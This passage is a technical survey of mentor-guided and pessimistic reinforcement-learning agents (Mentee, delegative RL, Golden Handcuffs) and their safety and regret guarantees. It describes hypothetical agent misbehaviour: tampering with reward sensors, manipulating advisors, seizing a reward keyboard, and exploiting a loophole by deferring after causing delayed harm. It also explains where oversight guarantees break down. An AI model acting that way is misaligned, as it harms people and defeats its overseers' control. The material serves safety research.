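p = Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}.

Here m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and k runs from 0 to m − 1 (or to the agent's age, if that is smaller). G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m mentored steps. The designer chooses the constant η.

The formula is easier to read as η times a weighted average of G(m, k)/m, the expected gain per mentored step. For each m there are m terms, whose weights add up to 1/(m(m + 1)). That is 1/2 for one-step stretches, 1/6 for two-step and 1/12 for three-step. Over all m, the weights add up to 1. So if Mentee expects to gain one bit per step over stretches of every length, and η is 0.1, it defers with probability 0.1. In the door example, the one-step term contributes 1/2 · 0.1 · 0.18, or 0.009.

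Mentee decides at every step whether to defer, but the older estimates, those with k above 0, ensure some minimum chance that it completes a whole stretch, as they do in Inq.

When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does.

Inq looks for the most informative plan, whereas Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's likely behaviour. If the robot using Mentee becomes convinced that the mentor never touches the door, it expects to learn nothing by deferring, so it stops deferring, even though going through the door would be very informative. In world A it may then stay in the first room forever and earn half of what it could.

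### Why deferring becomes rare

Cohen and colleagues prove two results, both with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

lim inf [V^Mentee(h_{<t}) − V^mentor(h_{<t})] ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

The limit inferior means that, for any margin above zero, Mentee's value eventually stays within that margin of the mentor's, or above it.

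The first result holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration becomes rare. Mentee's total expected information gain is at most the combined entropy of its two priors, but it would be infinite if the probability of deferring did not go to zero.

The second result holds because Mentee's predictions are accurate once it has stopped learning from the mentor. If its expected information gain from m mentored steps is almost zero, its predictions about those steps must be nearly correct, so it can estimate the mentor's value accurately. Like any Bayesian agent, it also comes to predict the results of its own policy correctly. Mentee chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, and the mentor's policy is one of the options. If both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, Mentee's value is at most 0.02 below the mentor's. It can also be much higher, because Mentee may combine what it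 has learned into a plan the mentor would never follow.

Like the proof for Inq, this proof requires a bounded effective horizon, which means that for every ε above zero, the horizon must stay below some fixed number of steps no matter how old the agent gets. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.

An agent that always deferred to the mentor would trivially match the mentor's performance. Cohen and colleagues point out that it could never do better than the mentor, and that the mentor's time is presumably valuable. They propose a rule under which the agent needs less and less of that time, even in general environments.

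However, the rule sets no deadline for the agent to stop deferring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the expected information gain with an agent that learns how often a slot machine pays out, starting from a uniform prior. The expected gain is about 0.28 bits for the first play, and about 0.007 bits for the next play after 100 plays, half of them successful. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of plays, so an agent that defers according to expected information could keep deferring occasionally for a long time.

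### How Mentee can still be destroyed

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues say, "There is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". They concede that Mentee might generalise badly from what it has seen and reach a state of destruction while trying to earn reward.

The one-way door shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for world A but is in world B, and the mentor always stays in the first room. A person watching would soon suspect that something is wrong with the second room, but Mentee wouldn't, because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and the environment as independent of each other. The mentor's choices change only what Mentee believes about the mentor, and the rewards in the first room are the same in both worlds, so the probability of world A stays at 0.9. Leaving has an expected value of 0.9,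 against 0.5 for staying, so the robot goes through the door on the first step when it doesn't defer.

The theorem still holds afterwards, because it compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position, and the mentor would get nothing behind the locked door either. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness, but the destruction theorem does not apply to Mentee, because Mentee does not have to try everything.

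Control also passes between Mentee and the mentor at random, one step at a time. The mentor might begin a manoeuvre that is safe only if the mentor finishes it, and Mentee might take over halfway. People therefore have to trust the mentor in every situation where Mentee might defer, including those that Mentee created.

The mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. But they believe that in many complex environments a mentor avoids some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The mentor would not recognise these sequences as dangerous, so it could not be relied on to block them. Mentee benefits from the mentor's habitual caution only on mentored steps.

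### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the 10×10 grids where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had all fallen into traps. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, and the reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Each policy on Mentee's list of possible mentor policies assigned a set of permitted moves to each cell, and the mentor chose among those moves at random. Four directions allow 15 non-empty sets, so with 100 cells the list had 15^100 policies. The computation was still manageable because Mentee could learn about each cell separately. A uniform prior over this list has an entropy of about 391 bits.

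On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the three other agents and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (plus or minus 2.5 percentage points). It beat the mentor because it could return to a dispenser once the mentor had led it there, while the mentor wandered off again. Mentee lost some reward when the mentor led it away from a dispenser, and an approximation in its planner slowed its return.

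The agents planned only six steps ahead. With their discount factor of 0.99, six steps cover about 6% of the discounted future, so the experiment does not test whether a mentor helps with plans as long as the effective horizon. The theorem also assumes exact Bayesian planning, while the agents estimated the value of plans from 1,200 simulated samples. The reported results come from a single random seed, though other seeds gave similar results.

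The grids also made it easy for Mentee to be careful when acting alone. Its prior gave equal probability to an unknown cell being empty or holding a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With a 25% chance of losing 30 units per step forever, entering an unknown cell looks like a very bad choice to any agent that maximises expected reward. The experiment therefore didn't test Mentee in the dangerous case, where it wrongly believes that an action is safe. The comparison also didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, which might have avoided the traps too, though it would probably have found fewer dispensers.

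### Learning from what the mentor avoids

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning uses the information that Mentee ignores. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. For example, under one hypothesis the robot is in world A and the advisor sometimes goes through the door, and under another the robot is in world B and the advisor never does. If the advisor keeps staying in the first room, world A becomes less likely.

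At each step the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks an action, and the agent observes both that action and the new state. The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, with a safety check added:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and adopts the best long-term policy for it.
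2. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would sometimes take this action in the current state under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. The agent updates its probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold θ.
4. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

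The check relies on two assumptions about the advisor. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state,

- it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and
- it takes some optimal long-term action with a probability above ε (again a separate number from the ε of the horizon).

The first condition makes the check meaningful because it means that no action the advisor sometimes takes leads into a trap. The second lets the agent discover the best action by watching the advisor. An ε-sane advisor can still earn very little reward. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor that acts completely at random meets both conditions, so an agent that always delegated could lose a fixed share of the attainable reward forever.

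Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to worlds A and B. In world A, the advisor goes through the door with probability 0.1 at each step, and in world B it never does. The threshold θ is 0.01.

When the robot draws world B, it plans to stay in the first room. The advisor would sometimes do this in either world, so the robot stays without asking. When it draws world A, it plans to go through the door. The advisor would never do this in world B, so the robot delegates. If the advisor goes through, the robot ends up in the good room. If the advisor stays, the odds of world A fall by a tenth.

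After 44 delegated steps on which the advisor stayed, the probability of world A drops below 0.01, so the robot discards A and stays in the first room for good. If the world is B, this is the right decision, and the robot has never been at risk. If the world is A, the robot wrongly discards it only if the advisor stays 44 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1%. Alone, the robot could not keep its regret below 0.25 in both worlds, but with the advisor's help, its regret in each can be close to zero if it is patient enough that 44 delegated steps hardly matter.

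### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the very beginning, so the agent gets no credit for acting well inside a trap. This is a stricter standard than the one for Mentee. Let N be the number of hypotheses, a the number of actions, and τ a measure of how much reward a repairable mistake can lose. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret, on the scale where the largest possible value is 1, is at most

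C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + a) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. In undiscounted units of reward, the regret grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−3/4), which is slower than the length of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), apart from a small probability of more.

If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the horizon becomes 100 times as long. The bound on normalised regret falls to about a third of its earlier value, and the number of delegations roughly triples. Since delegations grow much more slowly than the horizon, an agent with a long horizon needs the advisor for only a tiny share of its steps.

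The rate of 1/4 comes from balancing four sources of loss.

| Source of loss | Size, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | θ · N |
| Repairable mistakes carried over between intervals | τ/T |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ) · T · ln N/θ) |
| Delegating to an advisor who earns less | (1 − γ) · T · ln N · (1/ε + a)/θ² |

A lower threshold θ makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but also makes it delegate more often. A longer interval T reduces the second loss and increases the last two. If θ shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four losses shrink at the same rate. The designer therefore has to set θ and T in advance for a particular discount factor γ. A more far-sighted agent gets a lower threshold, which makes it more cautious.

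The number of delegations stays low for much the same reason as in Mentee. The agent starts with only ln N units of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation is expected to remove at least a certain amount of that uncertainty. The general bound is loose, though. It allows about 1,800 delegations for the robot at the door, while by the calculation above the robot needs no more than 44.

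The bound is also limited to small problems with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the agent must know how much reward each state gives. (The door example meets this last condition if we treat the good and the bad second room as different states.) Going from two hypotheses to ten multiplies the bound by about 15, and the horizon would have to be about 52,000 times as long to bring it back down. An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), shows that an agent can learn with infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be put in a list. That result gives no rate, and each environment must still have finitely many states.

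### Two misreadings of the method

Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there, but her algorithm is less strict. At the door, the robot stays in the first room on its own before it has ever seen the advisor stay, because under every hypothesis the advisor might stay. In an online discussion, *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, a reader asked Kosoy whether the agent worked as Cohen and colleagues describe, and she answered "Not quite". She explained that the agent generalises from what it has observed. If it had to wait for each exact state to recur, the regret bound would depend on the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses.

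Cohen and colleagues also say that the agent achieves finite regret if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. They omit the more demanding assumption that the mentor never enters a trap. "Finite" is also imprecise, because total regret grows without limit as γ approaches 1, though more slowly than the horizon.

In a comment on the 2017 version, Cohen also suspected that the result applied only to ergodic environments, because one of the proofs assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. But Kosoy's assumption only removes states that the agent could never reach. The room behind the one-way door is reachable from the start, so it stays in the model, and the agent still can't come back from it.

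In the discussion of *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, Kosoy claimed that her agent is safe "not just asymptotically". Her bound does apply to each discount factor close enough to 1, while the theorem about Mentee covers only the limit. But the agent can still discard the true hypothesis by bad luck, with a probability of at most about θ · N, and its later actions then have no guarantee. The agent is therefore safe only with high probability, and this depends on the advisor being sane.

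### When only the advisor knows the reward

Kosoy's earlier paper *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a harder version, in which the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and has to infer both from an advisor who knows them. The results cover general environments, not only Markov decision processes, but they require a much better advisor, who must be most likely to take the best action and less likely to take an action the worse it is.

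A parameter β measures how strongly the advisor prefers better actions. For an agent that plans about t steps ahead, the proof requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). A comment on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the exponent. The agent acts alone only if it expects to lose less than t^(−1/3)/β, which adds up to a loss of about t^(2/3)/β over t steps. It delegates on about t^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/β on each, which adds up to the same amount. Both losses go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

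Kosoy gives an example with three actions. The first leads into a trap with no reward, the second gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. For t = 1,000,000, and leaving out constants, the advisor may enter the trap with a probability of at most about e^(−10,000), but it only has to take the third action about 1% more often than the second. Such an advisor earns only about half the attainable reward. The agent does not know which action is which, so it delegates to the advisor for some 10,000 steps, roughly the number of observations needed to detect a 1% difference. From then on it takes the action the advisor chose most often, and it ends up earning almost all of the attainable reward.

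This shows that a mentor's errors do little damage if they are small and the agent can average them out, but fatal errors are different. A reader asked how the agent could be safe when an advisor of this kind always has some chance of entering the trap. Kosoy replied that this chance goes to zero as t grows, because the advisor has to become more careful as the agent plans further ahead. This is a strange requirement for a human advisor, whose error rate has no reason to depend on the agent's discount factor.

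*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* includes a comment in which Kosoy says she starts with generous assumptions and then relaxes them. The inverse version of delegative reinforcement learning requires the advisor to take the best action more often than any other. Delegative reinforcement learning itself requires only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. A later proposal, HTDL, requires even less.

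### States in which the advice goes wrong

An agent that learns from an advisor also has to avoid states where the advisor or the reward signal becomes unreliable, which Kosoy calls corrupt. For example, the agent might tamper with the sensor that measures its reward, or manipulate the advisor. In the 2017 version, Kosoy requires the advisor to be sane only in uncorrupted states, and never to move from one into a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption, and all hypotheses must agree about the rewards in uncorrupted states. Under these conditions, the regret shrinks at the same rate as before, (1 − γ)^(1/4).

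The agent avoids corruption the same way it avoids traps. If the advisor would never touch the reward sensor, the agent does not touch it either, unless it has ruled out every hypothesis under which the advisor leaves the sensor alone. MIRI, the research institute that supported Kosoy's work, announced in *New paper* (2019) that under certain assumptions the agent's reward and advice will never be corrupted, even by the agent's own advisor. But one of those assumptions is that the advisor does not cause corruption, so the theorem does not protect against an advisor who does.

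In the inverse version, the advisor has to be even more averse to corruption, acting as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever once corrupted. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong in general, because the agent may by then have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

### Advisors who make mistakes

Delegative reinforcement learning requires an advisor who avoids every catastrophe, and no human does. Surgeons and pilots sometimes make fatal mistakes, and nobody can be sure that an unfamiliar action is harmless in the long run. Kosoy acknowledges that her requirement is "unrealistic for humans in the real world". She adds that it makes the theory unsuitable for the use she cares about most, an AI that prevents catastrophes, because an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe doesn't need such an AI.

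Even a very rare mistake by the advisor can lead the robot to take the same action deliberately, because the algorithm checks only whether the advisor might take an action. Suppose the advisor in world B goes through the door by mistake once in a million steps, and the robot's hypotheses allow for this. The advisor would then sometimes go through the door in both worlds, so the action passes the check. The first time the robot draws world A, it goes through without delegating. With equal starting probabilities, it has a 50% chance of doing this in the first interval.

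In the discussion of *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, Kosoy describes several ways to relax the assumption. One version of the theory allows the advisor a small probability of losing long-term value or causing corruption. MIRI reports that the agent in this version can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone.

Another idea is to keep the agent's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's. If the advisor loses long-term value very slowly, then any policy close enough to the advisor's should also lose it slowly. This would address the problem at the door, because the agent could not take an action half the time if the advisor takes it once in a million steps. Kosoy suggests this for future work and does not give a proof. Staying close to the advisor would also limit how far the agent could improve on it.

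Kosoy also suggests judging the advisor by its own beliefs instead of by the true environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the advisor acts well according to its beliefs, and the agent considers those beliefs well calibrated, the agent does nearly as well as one that starts with the advisor's beliefs and uses them optimally. If the advisor wrongly believes that the second room is safe, the agent may follow it into the trap, but building the agent was still a good decision from the advisor's point of view. She argues that one cannot expect more, for the same reason that no policy succeeds in both worlds at the one-way door.

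To go beyond environments with finitely many states, Kosoy proposes assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. Another participant in the discussion of *Value learning is only asymptotically safe* objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately, and the guarantee would then hold to the same approximation. Whether that is good enough depends on the exceptions, and neither side offered evidence about how common they are.

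## Pessimism about situations never seen before

Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, but when it acts alone it takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, and that action can be fatal. A pessimistic agent judges an action by the bad outcomes that the evidence has not ruled out. If nobody has tried an action, the evidence rules out few of its possible bad outcomes, so the agent tends to avoid it even if its designers never thought of the danger.

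Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mention an algorithm from 1994 that plans for the worst case by maximising the lowest possible return, and experiments from 2003 in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Later methods, which prepare only for errors of a limited size in the agent's model, assume that the agent already knows roughly what happens in every state. It could learn this only by visiting the states it is supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need this knowledge, and its designers can choose how pessimistic it is.

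### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a prior over a countable list of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. These are the plausible models, written M_t^β. For each policy, the agent finds the plausible model in which that policy does worst, and it follows the policy whose worst case is best:

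π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_t^β} V^π_ν(h_{<t}).

With β = 0.95, the models left out of the set have a combined probability of less than 5%. So if the models in which an action is fatal have a combined probability of 5% or more, at least one of them must be in the set, and the agent plans as if that model were true.

The robot that went through the one-way door when it used Mentee's rule gives world A a probability of 90% and world B 10%, but it is in world B. With β = 0.8, world A alone exceeds the threshold, so the robot ignores world B and walks into the trap. With β = 0.95, it has to include world B. Leaving is then worth 0 in the worst case and staying is worth 0.5, so the robot stays. It also stays for any other β of 0.9 or more.

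The same robot would also stay put in world A, so it would miss the better room. Cohen and Hutter's formula is a variation on Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, with a minimum over models instead of a maximum. Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent needs a mentor to show it anything new.

### When the pessimist defers

Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. The pessimistic agent defers more often when the mentor might earn much more reward. At each step it does the following:

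1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes the value X of that mentor's policy in that world.
2. It computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers if X > Y + Z. It also defers if Y = 0, which means that no policy is sure to earn anything.

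For the robot in the first room with β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the mentor will go straight through the door and that the mentor will never leave. With probability 0.45 it draws world A and a mentor who leaves. Then X is 1, and Z is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the overall probability that the robot defers is about 11%. No other draw leads it to defer. If the mentor then goes through the door, the robot finds out which world it is in. If the mentor stays, the robot concludes that the mentor never leaves and stops deferring.

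The rule about Y = 0 uses a reward of zero as a threat. People have to keep the actual rewards above some small positive number, so that the threat never comes true and the agent can eventually discount it. Cohen notes that if people failed to do this, the performance guarantees would break but the safety guarantees would still hold. He makes this point in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post that has the same title as the paper and explains the agent in plainer terms.

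### Why the pessimist matches its mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf [V^{π^β}_μ(h_{<t}) − V^mentor_μ(h_{<t})] ≥ 0 as t → ∞,

where μ is the true environment. In other words, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, measured from the agent's current situation. The probability of deferring also goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists, that actual rewards stay above a fixed positive number, and that discounting is geometric. It holds for every β between 0 and 1.

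An agent that plans for the worst can still do this well because its worst case improves with experience. A false model either comes to agree with the truth about what happens under the agent's own behaviour, or loses probability until it drops out of the plausible set. Eventually all the plausible models predict the agent's future correctly, so the lowest of their estimates is correct too.

That argument covers only what the agent actually does, but the agent also learns what the mentor could achieve. Suppose the mentor's policy kept having a clearly higher value. The agent would then keep some fixed chance of deferring at those moments, so it would follow the mentor for any given number of steps infinitely often, and its plausible models would come to predict those steps correctly. If the mentor's advantage came within the next 100 steps, every plausible model would predict it, and the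 pessimistic agent would copy the mentor's behaviour. The advantage would therefore have to come after 100 steps, and by the same argument after 1,000 or any other number. But discounting makes rewards that far away almost worthless, so the mentor's policy can't keep having a clearly higher value.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, says in a comment on michaelcohen's post that the agent asks its mentor only finitely many times. The theorem shows only that the probability of asking goes to zero. This is a weaker claim, because an agent whose probability of asking falls as 1/t would never stop asking.

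### No unprecedented event without the mentor

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. An event E is a set of histories that end with an action, such as "the robot has just pushed the barrier". The theorem requires a list of every world model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and the true environment must be on this list. A program must also be able to recognise E within related limits. For example, if the world models may take any polynomial amount of time, recognising E may too.

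Under these conditions, for some constant c_E > 0,

P[for all t: if E has not happened before step t, then E does not happen at step t or the mentor chose the action] ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. The statement covers the agent's whole life, and the probability approaches 1 as β approaches 1. If people trust the mentor never to push the barrier, the probability that nobody ever pushes it is at least this high.

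The proof also shows what c_E is.

1. Let μ_E be a copy of the true environment in which every reward is 0 from the moment E happens. This copy is on the agent's list, because a program can run the true environment and check for E at each step.
2. Until E happens, μ_E and μ predict exactly the same things. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays where it started, and this ratio is c_E.
3. As long as the probability of μ_E is above 1 − β, it belongs to the plausible set. Any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds a policy with a positive worst case or defers.
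4. The agent can therefore be the first to cause E only if the probability of μ_E has fallen to 1 − β or below. That takes bad luck, in which chance events make the true environment look improbable. A standard result in probability theory says that the true model's probability ever falls to a fraction 1/c of its initial value with probability at most 1/c.

Since c_E · w(μ) is just the prior probability of μ_E, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

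The proof of the "Try Everything" lemma uses a similar imagined environment. It gives the maximum reward after the fifth push, so an agent with an optimality guarantee must push, whereas μ_E gives no reward after the first push, so the pessimist avoids pushing. μ_E also resembles the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. A Bayes-optimal agent can stay stuck because its experience never refutes the threat of hell, and the pessimist stays safe for the same reason.

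Designers only need an upper limit on how hard E is to recognise, not a written definition of it. michaelcohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Nobody knows how to define this formally, but a sufficiently large list of models would cover it.

### What counts as a precedent

The theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. Once the mentor pushes the barrier without harm, the theorem no longer applies to pushing the barrier. It might still apply to a narrower event, such as pushing the barrier while someone is standing behind it.

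Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Suppose E is "a visitor hits the floor of the lift shaft". The robot could knock the visitor over the edge and then defer while the visitor falls. The mentor would be in charge when E happened, so the theorem's guarantee would still be met. The robot would still have a reason not to do it, because in μ_E its rewards end a few steps after the push. But with γ = 0.99, harm that comes 500 steps later would reduce the worst-case value by less than 1%. michaelcohen points out that "the agent takes an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p" is itself an event that happens immediately. The theorem applies to this event if a program can recognise it within the limits, though recognising it may be much harder than recognising E.

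As a corollary, if a program can work out which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them goes to zero as β approaches 1. This doesn't make the agent an imitator of the kind described in the section after next. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the action "heads" gives a reward of 1 and "tails" gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its value is 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent's share of heads stays above one half in the long run, and an observer who records its choices will eventually be 99% sure that it isn't tossing a fair coin. This behavior is statistically new, but the agent couldn't improve on its mentor without being able to deviate from the mentor's habits.

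### How large β has to be

The safety bound is only useful if 1 − β is much smaller than the prior probability of μ_E. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor act for many steps first, to make the prior probability of the true environment large. But this leaves the ratio c_E unchanged. Suppose the agent is already almost certain of the true environment, and its prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit of program length. If recognising E adds 20 bits, c_E is about one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the designers need 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁸, or β = 0.99999999.

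An agent that pessimistic may hardly ever act. In a simple example, it gives probability 1/2 to a world in which rewards continue as normal, and probability 1/(2n(n + 1)) to each world in which all rewards stop at step n, whatever anyone does. By step t it has ruled out the worlds that would have stopped earlier, so the normal world has probability t/(t + 1). The next most probable world is the one in which rewards stop at step t. Every policy has value 0 there, so the agent defers whenever the plausible set includes that world. The set excludes it only when the normal world's probability exceeds β, which happens when t > β/(1 − β).

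| β | Steps for which the agent always defers |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 |
| 0.99999999 | about 100 million |

At one step per second, 100 million steps take more than three years. The figures depend on the invented prior, but they show why proving that deferring becomes rare in the limit may not be very reassuring.

michaelcohen himself doubts how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident that it is safe. He expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act and to be less likely to outperform people. Shah takes this to mean that a safe agent may end up always deferring. Taken literally, "always" contradicts the theorem, but he is right if the agent has to become useful within a human lifetime. Shah makes a similar criticism of attempts to limit an AI system's impact. He thinks it unclear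 whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still leave a system useful enough to replace its competitors. All the same, he thinks that aversion to risk in new situations deserves more attention than it gets.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would be useful. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, so they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor. But at β = 0.99, the safety theorem covers an event only if μ_E has a prior probability above 1%. The argument for usefulness and the guarantee of safety therefore apply to very different levels of pessimism.

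Safety in practice might not require as much pessimism as the theorem does. michaelcohen describes an agent running on a computer in Oxford that considers two hypotheses about what determines its reward: how satisfied the human operators are, or which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. A reward maximiser that took the keyboard hypothesis seriously enough would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimist with both hypotheses in its plausible set expects this to leave the operators dissatisfied, which would mean low reward under the first hypothesis, so the plan has a low worst-case value. michaelcohen thinks a much lower β would be enough here than the theorem requires to prevent everyone's death. Cohen and Hutter call this only a plausible motivation for pessimism, and they hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

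### Golden Handcuffs

A newer agent, Golden Handcuffs, from April 2026, replaces the set of plausible worlds with the possibility of a very large loss. It is named after the pay packages that make employees reluctant to risk their jobs. The actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. Otherwise, it plans like AIXI, whose prior favours environments with short programs.

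After a long time with good rewards, the agent has a lot to lose from anything new. It yields control to a mentor whenever the highest value it can expect falls to −1 or below. A small belief in disaster is enough for this. Suppose the agent gives probability p to a reward of −L at every step from now on. Otherwise its value is at most 1, so its expected value is at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1).

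This is −1 or less if p ≥ 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, it is enough for the agent to believe that the chance of disaster is 0.2%. If the agent expected a value of only 0.5 without a disaster, about 0.15% would be enough.

The parameter L plays much the same role as β. An agent with β = 0.998 also gives a disaster serious weight once its probability reaches 0.2%. The 2020 pessimistic agent gives equal weight to all fatal outcomes that are plausible enough, whereas Golden Handcuffs weighs them by probability. Golden Handcuffs needs no special rule for risk aversion, because a loss of 999 dominates an ordinary average.

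Suppose the second room in world B might give the robot at the one-way door a reward of −999 instead of 0. Leaving is then worth more than 0.5 only if the probability of world B is below 0.05%. A Bayes-optimal robot without this pessimism would leave if the probability were below 50%. Staying in the first room has an expected value of 0.5, so the robot doesn't need to call a mentor, who takes over when even the robot's best option looks dangerous.

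An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so mentors also take over at random. When the agent is in control at step t, it starts a "rollout" with probability η(t), picking one of its mentors to act for H(t) steps in a row. This lets the mentor finish a long plan, whereas Mentee and the 2020 pessimist defer one step at a time.

### Novelty as program length

To rule out unprecedented events, Golden Handcuffs measures novelty by the length of computer programs. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes any history and correctly outputs whether event E has just occurred. "The robot has just gone through the door" has a short program if the door is easy to detect in the robot's observations, while "The robot has just ruined someone's career" would need a much longer one.

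The agent cannot rule out that the first occurrence of E will set off permanent punishment. For every event with a recognising program, some environment behaves just like the real one until that program answers yes, and pays −L from then on. Describing this environment takes only K(E) bits more than describing the normal one, plus a fixed number. The probability of punishment right after E is therefore at least about 2^(−K(E)), apart from a constant factor. If this exceeds 2/(L + 1), the agent will not cause E itself. The exact result is that if

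L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. The constant C is the same for all events. With a large enough L, this holds with certainty, while the theorem about the pessimist of 2020 leaves a small chance of failure.

The guarantee also gives some protection after the first time. The agent may cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E)−C).

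If L is 1,024 times as large as the first guarantee requires, mentors must have caused the event nearly 40 times before the agent may do so. One accident by a mentor isn't enough to let the agent cause the event, though it could be for the 2020 pessimist. If a simple catastrophic event occurs, a mentor takes over immediately afterwards and can shut the agent down.

These guarantees need a very large L, since each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. If K(E) + C is 40 bits, L must be about a trillion. L = 999 covers only events for which K(E) + C is less than 10 bits, and the designers do not calculate C, which alone could exceed 10 bits. The 0.2% threshold therefore illustrates well how the trigger works but provides no useful guarantee.

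A larger L also makes the agent call its mentors more often. The expected number of times the value falls to −1 or below is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. With γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps for L = 999 and nearly 7 quadrillion for an L of a trillion. The actual number of steps could be far lower. But as with the pessimist when β is close to 1, the setting that makes the guarantee strong also weakens the assurance that the agent will soon act by itself.

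Judging novelty by program length can also make the agent treat a situation as new when people would not. For example, a short program can check whether exactly one million steps have passed, because one million has a short description. If L is large enough, the agent hands over to a mentor at that step even though nothing unusual has happened.

### How well it performs

The performance guarantee compares the agent with its best mentor from whatever situation the agent is in, excluding mentors that the agent picks with a probability close to zero. For every ε > 0, the expected number of steps, out of the first T, on which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The share of such steps therefore tends to zero. Mentee and the pessimist of 2020 have guarantees only in the limit, without a rate. The guarantee here requires that the actual rewards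 never be negative.

The exponent 2/3 comes from the rollout schedule,

η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)).

If η(t) were t^(−a), rollouts would take up about T^(1−a) of the first T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The term in the proof that accounts for what the agent has not yet learned about its mentors grows as T^(2a). A larger a makes rollouts rarer, which reduces the first amount and increases the second. The two grow at the same rate when a is 1/3.

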